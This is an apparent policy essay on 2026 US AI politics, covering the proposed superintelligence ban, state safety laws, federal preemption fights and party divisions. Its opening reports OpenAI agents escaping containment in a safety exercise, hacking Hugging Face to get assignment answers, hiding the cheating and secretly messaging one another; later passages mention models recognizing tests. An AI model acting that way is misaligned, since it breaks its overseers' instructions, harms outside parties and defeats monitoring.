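Their best evidence that people can lose control of AI comes from July 2026. More than a thousand of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to an assignment. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) adds that the agents tried to hide the cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Bernie Sanders's Senate office said that the agents exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

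The agents broke out to complete an assignment, much as the boat in Jack Clark's story crashed in circles to score points. The episode is therefore weak evidence that an AI will seek power over people, but much better evidence that a capable system may break rules to finish a task and that its developer may be slow to notice.

Sanders and his allies also rely heavily on the companies' own statements. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Bernie Sanders's Senate office collected statements from lab leaders open to slowing down. Elon Musk said he would "certainly slow down AI and robotics" if he could. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if other companies and countries did too, and Amodei said something similar. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had also each promised in writing to stop or delay development if a model became too dangerous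 for their safeguards. Sanders's office complained that none of them had taken meaningful steps to back this up.

Sanders's bill is a fairly good answer to the charge that such warnings are an attempt at regulatory capture. It would halt the labs' most valuable work and expose their staff to prison, so if the warnings were meant to win friendly regulation, they have not persuaded him to propose it.

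Sacks objects more simply that labs that think AI is moving too fast can slow down without a law, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, has repeated this argument. The condition Hassabis attached to his support shows why they don't. A lab that pauses alone loses customers and researchers to its rivals, and someone else builds the dangerous model a few months later anyway. If all the labs would prefer to go slower but none will go first, a rule that binds all of them gives them what they want. The same reasoning applies between countries, but there the advocates of a pause have a harder problem, because Congress can't bind a Chinese company like Alibaba.

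Casar complains that AI companies face no binding rules in the United States. He said in the September press release that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". The comparison is a little unfair, because AI companies are subject to ordinary laws on fraud, hacking and negligence. But a food truck generally needs a permit and a health inspection before it sells anything, and Congress had set no similar requirements for AI models. Casar also told reporters that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". Wiener had made the same point two years earlier, when California's governor vetoed his first bill. Wiener said the veto meant that companies building an extremely powerful technology "face no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

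Sanders's argument about power does not depend on a prediction that AI will escape human control. He objects to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" deciding the future of humanity, and would presumably still object if their AI did exactly what they told it to. Sacks also worried about concentrated power, but he feared an alliance between the state and a few companies. Sanders's remedy would do little to ease that fear, because it would let a federal department decide which companies may build advanced AI.

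On jobs, Sanders again quotes AI executives. The findings in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) include Musk's statement that "AI and robots will replace all jobs" and Amodei's prediction that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The bill's text, on Sanders's Senate website, adds a reported plan at Amazon to replace at least 600,000 warehouse workers with robots. These are forecasts from executives whose companies gain if customers believe that AI can replace workers, so they are better evidence of what the companies are trying to do than of what will happen. Hawley has taken the more modest approach of seeking data. In November 2025, he and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill that would make large employers tell the Labor Department about layoffs caused by AI.

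### From incident reports to a pause

Their weakest demand is incident reporting, which requires a company to tell the government when something goes badly wrong. Wiener arrived at it after failing to get more. His first bill, SB 1047, would have applied to models that cost over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, build in a way to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors, and they would have been barred from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that a law based on a model's size could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed Wiener's SB 53, which lets companies decide whether to release a model. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols, protect whistleblowers, and report "critical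 safety incidents" to the state within 15 days of discovering them, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

Bores's RAISE Act was similarly scaled back. The legislature passed a version that would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated it down to something close to California's law before signing it in December 2025. The signed version kept a 72-hour deadline, which is shorter than California's.

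The deadlines start when a company discovers an incident. If a developer takes two weeks to notice that its agents have escaped, as OpenAI did, California might not hear about it until a month after the escape, and New York until about 17 days after. California might not hear about it at all, because its definition of a critical incident covers a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless the developer was running a test designed to provoke the deception.

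Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would have the Energy Department test the most advanced AI systems to find dangers before they cause harm. Developers would have to hand over whatever the department needed for the tests, including the model itself. A developer that refused could not deploy its system and would pay at least $1 million a day. The department already oversees the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, so it has experience with classified work on dangerous technology. Under a narrower plan from Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, companies would do the testing for catastrophic risks themselves and report the results.

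Hawley's bill requires developers to take part in testing but sets no standard that a model must meet, and testing alone doesn't stop a model from being released. Under pre-release review, the government can also block the release of a model that fails. Drug regulation works this way, but a model, unlike a drug, may behave better because it is being tested. Clark reported that Anthropic's model sometimes seemed aware of its situation, and a model that can recognize a test may pass it without being safe. Pre-release review would also have come too late to prevent the hacking by OpenAI's agents, which happened during an exercise inside the company.

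A pause avoids both problems by stopping companies from training the next model. Legislators usually define which models to pause by the computation used to train them, because computation is easier to measure than intelligence. Sanders and Casar chose 10^25 operations, the figure at which the European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40% of their peak speed, would take about a month to perform that many operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that it took about twice as many to train GPT-4, which was at the frontier when it was released in March 2023, three years before the proposal.

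A limit like this becomes less effective as methods improve. If the computation needed for a given level of ability halves every year, then after three years a company can build a model that once took 8 × 10^25 operations without exceeding 10^25. The government has to keep lowering the limit or accept that companies will be able to build models the pause was meant to prevent.

The data center moratorium that Sanders proposed with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, is a different measure, though people often confuse the two. It would stop anyone from building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passed a safety law, but companies could still train models in existing ones. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, opposes the moratorium for this reason among others. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* calls a domestic ban on data centers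 "unilateral disarmament" and argues that companies could still reach superintelligence with better algorithms or by building abroad.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The idea of banning superintelligence is older than any of these bills. Wikipedia's *Superintelligence ban* traces it to early 21st-century debates and to warnings about self-improving AI from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. It became a political demand on 22 October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the 2023 pause letter, published a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

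The signatories got more attention than the sentence they signed. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists most responsible for modern AI. Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed, and so did Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Prince Harry and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak also signed. Another signatory wrote in a guest commentary for RUSI, a British defense institute, that more than 800 prominent figures had signed, and called a prohibition the "common-sense response" to a risk of extinction.

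People who agree on little else could sign the statement partly because it is so short. The signatories did not say which systems would count as superintelligence, who would enforce the prohibition, or how anyone would know that scientists had reached a consensus. Researchers disagree so widely about the danger that a prohibition lasting until they agree could last for a very long time. The signatories also did not ask for anything to be done about existing models. Someone who wanted AI companies to build many other things, such as faster cancer research tools, could sign without contradicting themselves.

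### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced a bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The bill goes further than the Statement. Its prohibition would be permanent, with no conditions for lifting it, and it would also pause advanced AI systems that fall well short of superintelligence.

The bill defines superintelligence by what a system can do. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's first summary, dated September 3, included any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. By the time they introduced the bill, they had raised the threshold to a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). A model that was only as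 good as a competent lawyer, programmer and accountant might have met the first definition but would probably not meet the later one. The bill also covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, however it performs on other tasks.

To stop development before it reaches superintelligence, the bill also outlaws six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which it defines as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The six include a system's ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, get around restrictions and hack into computers, and modify its own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of the six, and using it only inside the company would count as deployment.

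The pause on models trained with 10^25 or more operations would start at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The bill gives no date for that. Congress would have to fund the department and the president would have to appoint people to run it, so an administration that disliked the pause could end it only by setting up the department. Congress would prolong the pause if it underfunded the department.

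After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit a plan before developing a model and get approval before releasing it. A board of scientific and technical experts would advise the department. The department would monitor frontier systems from start to finish and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown. If someone built a superintelligence anyway, the department would supervise its destruction. The bill does not specify how officials would destroy a system that could disempower humanity, though its sponsors would no doubt reply that this difficulty is why they want to stop development earlier.

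Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty Sanders and Casar likened to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the two politicians called "the corporate death penalty", a phrase Stoll highlighted in *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Superintelligence Ban With ‘Corporate Death Penalty’*. The term usually means the government revokes a company's charter and forces it to dissolve.

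The bill would also make it American policy to seek agreements banning superintelligence everywhere, and to use export controls for the same purpose. Sanders compared this with Ronald Reagan's nuclear arms negotiations with Mikhail Gorbachev, as Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. But the American pause would begin before China had agreed to anything, and Casar acknowledged that people in the tech industry and elsewhere objected to this. Hassabis and Amodei had both supported slowing down only if other countries did the same.

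Some people who work at the labs endorsed the bill anyway. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind and was speaking for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path.

### Would the bill outlaw AI that already exists?

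In *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, Del Schlangen argued that the ban would cover AI systems that already exist. He relied on the sponsors' September press release, in which they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers". Both abilities are on the list of precursor traits, and any one trait is enough to make a system illegal. He also pointed out that the criminal penalties extend to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. This matters because developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it. Someone who trained a large model knowing that it might have one of the traits would be taking a serious legal risk.

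The word "possess" adds to the problem because anyone can download an open model. If such a model showed a listed trait, the ban would seem to apply to a university laboratory or a hobbyist with a copy, as well as the company that made the model.

Casar had partly answered this when he introduced the bill, telling reporters that it would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about the medical breakthroughs the technology might bring. The pause does apply only above a certain size, but the ban on precursor traits applies to systems of any size. His argument for the bill is a better reply. He said that companies had gone in four years from the first ChatGPT to "AI models so powerful they cannot be properly controlled". Someone who believes that will want the law to cover the best existing models, and will see the provision for removing dangerous capabilities as a way for companies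 to make them legal again. The critics are still right about the wording, and a voter who heard only the title would be surprised to learn that a bill to ban superintelligence could make current products illegal.

Some of the doubts came from people who want AI regulated. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had urged the Senate to create an AI agency in 2023, opposed the plan on the day Sanders and Casar announced it. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepted that a temporary pause, even one lasting years, might be necessary, but thought a permanent ban by one country was too broad and would guarantee that the United States fell behind. He also thought the plan took too little account of how hard it is to measure what an AI can do. He preferred wording by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, under which companies could build more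 powerful systems only after showing "with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that they could control them. That gives a company a reason to spend money on safety, because it can earn permission. Under a permanent ban, a company that had completely solved how to control its systems would still have to ask Congress to change the law. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but also wanted "a more measured approach".

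Casar has since proposed a narrower measure. In November 2026 he posted "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. He told a podcast that a "skinny bill" on this alone would be "a really important priority" in the next Congress. He still supports the broader proposal. When Amodei proposed a law to slow the development of advanced AI, Casar responded that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

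A shorter bill would have to define recursive self-improvement, which the longer one mentions once and never defines. That will be difficult, because the labs already use AI to help develop AI. The day before Casar's post, the evaluation group METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, and it attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. A ban on all such use would stop work that every leading lab now does daily, while a ban only on AI working without people could be easy to evade, since a company could keep a few researchers to approve whatever the AI proposed.

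## Does the split follow party lines?

The split mostly doesn't follow party lines. Republican leaders tried twice in 2025 to get Congress to block state AI laws, and both times other Republicans helped stop them. President Trump then tried to block the laws by executive order, and Republican governors objected to that too. Democrats opposed the first attempt as a bloc, but in 2026 they divided over how far to accommodate the AI industry.

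These fights over preemption are a useful test because politicians had to commit themselves in votes, letters and lawsuits. The test is imperfect because a governor may defend state AI laws out of concern about AI or only to keep a governor's powers.

### The moratorium in the budget bill

In May 2025 House Republicans added a clause to Trump's "One Big Beautiful Bill" that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. The bill, which passed the House by one vote, dealt mostly with taxes, welfare and the border, so a Republican who disliked the clause could vote against it only by voting against most of the president's program.

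Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, then one of Trump's best-known supporters in Congress, voted for the bill and later said she hadn't known the clause was there. The Washington Examiner reported that she would otherwise have voted no, and that her vote would have been enough to defeat the bill. Greene called the clause a violation of states' rights and said nobody knew what AI would be able to do in a decade, which is close to what many people who worry about catastrophe say. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, refused to remove the clause. He considered it vital for national security, according to Caldwell (2025) in *Speaker Johnson, Marjorie Taylor Greene at Loggerheads on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*.

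In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas took charge of the clause. Senators can pass a budget bill with a simple majority, but only if its provisions affect the budget, and a ban on state laws doesn't obviously do that. The Senate's version therefore tied the ban to federal funding, so that states that enforced their AI laws would risk losing their share of a $42 billion program to extend broadband.

Seventeen of the country's 27 Republican governors (2025) asked Congress on 27 June to remove the clause. They included Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who had been Trump's press secretary, and Spencer Cox of Utah. They praised the rest of the bill and Trump's "vision of American AI dominance", and they accepted that the US was competing with China over AI. But they wanted to keep laws they already had, such as Arkansas's ban on sexually explicit AI images of real people and Utah's requirement that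 companies tell customers when they are dealing with an AI. They also complained that Congress would suspend these laws for ten years with no federal rules to replace them.

The governors did not mention extinction or loss of control. They wanted AI to be built quickly and regulated, so neither "accelerationist" nor "doomer" describes them well.

Many others besides the governors opposed the moratorium. *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats, lists 40 state attorneys general, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress among the opponents.

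Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was the senator who mattered most. According to Inside Privacy, she feared that the clause would undermine state laws protecting children online and consumers' privacy. Over the last weekend of June, she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that would have cut the ban to five years and exempted some laws, including those on child safety and deepfakes (Gross, 2025, *Senate votes 99-1 to remove AI moratorium from megabill*). The deal collapsed within about a day. Blackburn then joined Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, in an amendment to remove the clause, and early on 1 July the Senate passed the amendment 99 to 1.

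That vote is weaker evidence that the two parties agree about AI than it looks, though people often cite it as proof. Republicans held 53 seats and every Democrat opposed the clause, so four Republicans were enough to remove it. The Markup (2025) described the Republican dissenters as "a handful". Once they had decided to oppose the clause, the other Republicans had nothing to gain by defending something unpopular that would lose anyway. Cruz himself voted to remove it. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed the budget bill as a whole, cast the only vote to keep it, according to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*.

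The vote was a defeat for Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, which had made the clause their top priority, and for David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, Trump's two main technology advisers, who had supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strike AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Cruz blamed China, California's governor Gavin Newsom, a teachers' union leader and left-wing groups that wanted "woke AI". He did not mention the Republican governors and attorneys general who had also opposed the clause. He presented a split within his own party as a fight with Democrats, as the White House would in 2026.

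### The defense bill

In November Trump asked Congress to try again, either in a separate bill or in the defense bill, which attracts measures that might not pass alone because Congress passes it every year. Sacks led a late push to use the defense bill, and the major AI developers supported it, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips.

Many of the same Republicans objected. Greene wrote that "federalism must be preserved". Sanders of Arkansas opposed it again, and more than 200 state legislators sent Congress a letter, according to The Washington Stand, a conservative Christian outlet. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida had not signed the governors' letter in June, but he was now among the loudest opponents. He called the measure "a subsidy to Big Tech" that would let technology companies run wild. He had also been criticizing Trump on other subjects for months, according to StateScoop's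 *State AI law moratorium omitted from 2026 defense bill*, so AI may not have been his only reason.

Democrats objected as well. In a published letter to the leaders of both parties, Matsui (2025), a House Democrat from California, opposed the defense-bill measure and an executive order that the White House was drafting.

On 2 December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, told reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Josh Hawley, a Missouri senator, posted "Good" and called the measure a terrible provision that should stay out. Leaders dropped it before a vote, so the number of Republicans who would have opposed it is unknown. Some may have supported preemption but not wanted to delay a defense bill for it.

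Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* blamed the defeats on Scalise and Cruz's approach. Both times, they had asked Congress to block state rules without offering a real federal standard in exchange. This united child-safety groups, Steve Bannon, people worried about AI catastrophe and Bernie Sanders, who could all oppose a ban on state laws without agreeing on what should replace them. If so, the coalition was opposing one particular offer and a better one might split it, as happened among the Democrats in 2026.

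### Trump's executive order

Trump signed his order on 11 December 2025. He had argued that week that companies could not be expected to get "50 Approvals every time they want to do something". That exaggerates what states were asking for. California's SB 53, for instance, lets companies decide for themselves whether to release a model.

DeSantis replied that an executive order "doesn't/can't preempt state legislative action" because only Congress can do that, and that Congress had proposed no coherent rules of its own and had just tried to stop the states from acting, the Washington Examiner reported. He was right about the law, and the order avoids the problem by using lawsuits, grants and federal agencies. Trump's order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely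 to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" ones. States on that list would lose some of the remaining broadband money, the same threat the Senate had just rejected. Other agencies had to consider withholding grants from states unless they agreed not to enforce their AI laws. The order also made Sacks a consultant on almost all of these steps.

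At the signing, Sacks said that the country needed a single federal standard "and that's what the EO says", according to E&E News' *Trump goes to war with states over AI*. The order doesn't contain a standard but tells Sacks and Kratsios to draft one for Congress, which may not override state laws on child safety, data centers or states' own use of AI. These exceptions seem designed to satisfy Republicans like Blackburn, but they apply only to the draft law, so the task force could still sue over a child-safety law.

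Some Republicans in Congress praised the order. Newsom called it a "con job". Cox instead wanted an order "focused on human flourishing" that would leave states free to protect children and families, according to KSL's *Some Utah Republicans push back on Trump's order on AI regulation*.

Republican states also had AI measures to protect. E&E News reported that by July 2025, 38 states had adopted or enacted about 100 AI measures that year. About a quarter of all the bills introduced came from California, New York and Illinois, which Democrats run, but only 23 states had Democratic governors, so at least 15 of the 38 states that acted had Republican ones.

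The administration treated Democratic and Republican states differently when it began to act. The attorney general set up the task force on 9 January 2026 (Justice Department, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*, 2026). In April the department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado, whose law against "algorithmic discrimination" was the only state law Trump had named in the order. The department argued that the law violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it makes companies prevent unintended differences between races and sexes but excuses discrimination meant to promote diversity. Colorado's law was a safe target because Republicans who disagree about AI mostly agree about diversity programs.

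There was no such agreement in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, had proposed HB 286, which would have required risk assessments for frontier models, child protection plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections. Roll Call (2026) reported that the White House sent a one-page memo in February 2026 calling it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". The memo gave no legal reasons. Fiefia had already criticized Trump's order on TikTok. In December 2026 he was still arguing about preemption, on a panel with a technology industry representative and a privacy advocate (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

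### Republicans: technology allies and populists

Sacks, Kratsios, Cruz and the House leadership want AI regulation to be light and federal. Their main reason is competition with China. Scalise told reporters in June 2026 that he was against "any form of preventing innovation in America".

The populists think this policy serves the wrong people. Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies said that Trump's "primary adviser is a representative of Big Tech" (Weigel, 2025, *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*). Toscano wanted Trump to listen instead to religious Americans, workers and child safety campaigners. Bannon talks mostly about lost jobs. Some populists have an older grievance. One of the original leaders of the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement begun in 2009, wrote in The Washington Times (2026) that the billionaires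 now courting the Republican Party were the ones who had censored conservatives for years and silenced Trump after the 2020 election.

Sacks's fear of censorship made him wary of regulators. The populists think the companies did the censoring on their own and will do it again if nobody restrains them.

The populists' most visible organization in 2026 was Humans First, which campaigns for an "America First AI policy". Its chair, Amy Kremer, is a longtime Tea Party figure with a record of supporting Trump. She helped organize the 6 January 2021 rally in Washington that preceded the attack on the Capitol. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* quotes her as saying that technology companies had "built a moat around the White House" but that grassroots pressure could still move the president.

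In May 2026 more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon, signed a Humans First letter asking Trump to have the government test and approve the most powerful models before release. The letter goes further than Hawley's bill, which requires only testing. Most of the White House held the opposite view, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Even the officials who liked testing had backed away from having the government approve models.

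Other conservatives attacked the group as "astroturf", a fake grassroots campaign. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* traced part of the group's origins to the effective altruism movement, whose donors Sacks had accused of funding a "Doomer Industrial Complex". In *Fake MAGA?*, in the conservative Daily Wire, Berrien reported that the group was using a left-wing network to set up its protests against data centers. The group's spokesman, Chris Barron, had been a Trump surrogate in 2016. When people pointed out that liberals with anti-Trump signs had turned up at the protests, he answered that Trump's movement had always grown by winning over people who weren't yet Republicans.

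The charge is about who helped start the group, and even if true, it would not show that the signers were insincere. Bannon had been warning about AI and jobs for a year before the letter, and the others signed it in their own names.

The administration also unofficially kept its distance from Humans First. In Axios' *AI scrambles the political map*, an unnamed source familiar with the administration said that nobody in the group had "any access, visibility, or influence in the White House at all". A source who wanted to make a critic look unimportant would say this even if it were false, but the claim is consistent with White House policy in May, which was the reverse of what the group had asked for.

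### Democrats: fight the industry or court it

The technology industry's alliance with Trump gave Democrats an obvious opponent. They had just won governor's races in New Jersey and Virginia with candidates who attacked data centers over electricity prices. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate influence on government, told Axios, "Voters don't like subsidizing rich people" (*Inside Democrats' AI division*, 2026). Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar wanted the party to go much further.

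Other Democrats thought this was a mistake. An unnamed House staffer told Axios that if Democrats "just condemn data centers" they might look as one-sided as the Republicans. The industry had also moved sharply to the right, and some Democrats feared losing what support they still had in Silicon Valley. Riki Parikh, a lobbyist who wants AI made safer, recommended following the example of his former boss, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia. Warner opened his reelection campaign by talking about job losses and promising that innovation could give everyone "a fair shot at the American dream".

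The two sides clashed in January 2026 over a new House Democratic commission on AI, co-chaired by Ted Lieu of California, Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina. Eleven advocacy groups complained to Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, that the commission's leaders had deep ties to large technology companies. They did so on 8 January, the day the co-chairs were due to hold their first meeting with him. The groups wanted a clear break with Trump's "deregulatory vision". Lieu said the commission's aim was a federal standard, and that he was asking the industry whether it wanted rules "coming from 17 states" or from Congress. This must have sounded to the groups like the case for preemption.

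Five months later, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a draft bill to set federal rules for frontier developers and stop states from regulating AI development for three years. The commission rejected it the same day, saying it did "not meet the enormity of the moment". The AFL-CIO, the country's largest federation of unions, and the American Civil Liberties Union also opposed its preemption of state laws, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026).

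The groups may have misjudged the commission in January, or their pressure may have worked. Lieu said the bill lacked the support it needed from members and organizations to pass. He added that the commission spoke only for itself, not for the party's leaders. Either way, politicians who are friendly to the industry can still refuse its main demand.

The draft also shows why Democrats had been able to stay united in 2025. Cruz had offered them nothing in exchange for giving up state laws, so they could say no whether or not they liked the industry. Once Trahan offered federal rules, Democrats had to decide how much those rules were worth. Obernolte had trouble with his own party too, as Scalise said he would look to a different Republican, the chairman of the Energy and Commerce Committee, for an AI bill.

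Democrats also disagreed at the state level. In 2026, Kathy Hochul, New York's centrist governor, ordered a one-year halt to new data centers, the first by any state. Kristen Gonzalez, a progressive state senator who had wanted a three-year halt, then toured the state, including its Republican areas, to press Hochul to sign a stricter law.

### Were the parties sorting in 2026?

There are some signs that Republicans are moving toward acceleration and Democrats toward restraint, and most of them trace back to Trump. In September 2026 he called the claim that AI would take over the world a hoax. Kovacs (2026) reported in *‘Deviants’ foul play’* that he put it in the same class as "Russia collusion" and his impeachments. Trump has always blamed Democrats for those, so by making the comparison he invites Republicans to see alarm about AI as another Democratic attack on him. A White House official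 had criticized Democrats more directly that summer, saying in response to Hochul's order that "Democrats want to stifle innovation and weaken America's competitive edge over China".

Boudreaux (2026) reported in *Trump bashes AI regulations as rift in Congress widens* that some Republicans in Congress followed the president's lead. Johnson said that the industry's concerns about AI wiping out humanity were overstated and that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China.

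But within days, more than a dozen Republican lawmakers contradicted Trump, telling the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks of AI seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). That is about one in twenty of the Republicans in Congress, but most of the rest had not told a reporter whether they agreed with him. Tillis, who had cast the only vote to keep the moratorium, rejected the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to take the lead in writing the rules. He was retiring and had little to fear from Trump. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, had more to lose, but he said of frontier models that "guardrails there make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*, 2026). In October Hawley was still causing trouble for the White House with what Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating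 a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026) called his "populist push".

Politicians also kept forming alliances across party lines. Casar was looking for libertarian Republicans to work with on AI surveillance. In June Sanders proposed that the government take a 50% stake in the largest AI companies, and the same week Trump said he would talk to the companies about giving the public a share.

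Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in mid-September that neither party had settled on a plan and that their leaders were also divided. The Republican president and the Republican leader of the Senate disagreed about whether Congress should regulate frontier AI at all. Jeffries cited Trahan's work as an example of what Democrats were doing on AI, three months after the Democratic commission had rejected her draft.

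AI still divided both parties internally in late 2026. Republicans disagreed about whether to restrain AI companies. Nearly all Democrats wanted some restraints, but they disagreed about how strict these should be and whether to give up state laws to get them. Party was therefore a more reliable guide to whether a politician wanted restraints among Democrats than among Republicans.

The split could quickly become more partisan. Smith (2026) notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. The next AI bill to reach Trump will therefore come from a Democratic Congress. Republicans who could call for guardrails while their own leaders controlled the agenda may find it harder to vote for a Democratic bill that their president calls a response to a hoax.

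## How did the White House's position change during 2026?

The White House took AI-enabled cyberattacks more seriously as 2026 went on, but it never agreed to impose binding safety rules on AI companies. In the spring, officials considered reviewing the most capable models before release. In June, President Trump signed an order that let companies choose whether to take part in such reviews. In September, when the heads of the leading labs asked for a slower pace and outside oversight, he called the danger a hoax. Two weeks later, he signed a voluntary safety accord with their companies.

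David Sacks, who had done most to bring the word "doomer" into government, was no longer an official when most of this happened. He was AI czar until March, according to Riley (2026), in *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*. But he kept much of his influence. On 15 September, *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) called him "Trump's influential AI adviser". In October the administration lined him up to advise its new AI task force from outside government, along with Condoleezza Rice, George W. Bush's former secretary of state.

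### The spring security scare

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI withheld general access to two new models, Mythos and GPT-5.5, because both turned out to be very good at cyberattacks.

Nearly all large programs contain mistakes, and some of them let an outsider break in. A model that finds these flaws quickly helps both a bank that wants to repair its software and a thief who wants to rob the bank. If both get the model on the same day, the thief has the advantage until the repairs are done, because he needs only one serious flaw and the bank has to find and repair them all. Giving the bank the model a month earlier lets it finish many of the repairs before the thief starts looking. The order in which people get access can therefore matter a great deal, even if everyone gets the model in the end.

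The administration had spent a year arguing with doomers, but it could accept the danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks without much embarrassment. This danger comes from people misusing an obedient tool, possibly for a foreign government, rather than from an AI with its own aims. In its 2025 Action Plan, the White House had already proposed testing whether frontier models could help carry out cyberattacks. Withholding a product also costs a company money, which makes the warning more convincing than a speech, although skeptics could still see it as advertising.

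The White House then considered having AI models reviewed before release. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, compared the idea to drug approval. A similar rule for AI would have let officials keep a model off the market. It would have been much stricter than Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's testing bill, or the Utah bill that the White House had called "unfixable" in February.

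In *Trump's AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate*, published in Techdirt on 5 May 2026, Mike Masnick argued that the administration had a habit of scrapping things, discovering that they were necessary, and hastily rebuilding them in a worse form. President Biden had ordered the developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Some venture capitalists hated that order, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. If the government had started approving models, the charge of hypocrisy would have been hard to rebut.

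It never did. In May, Trump's populist allies, organized by the campaign group Humans First, asked him for this kind of approval, but by then even the officials who liked testing had backed away from it. Trump put off signing an order that month and signed it on 2 June, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts had asked companies to give the government 90 days of early access to their models, but the signed order asked for 30, a change reflected in the title of Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

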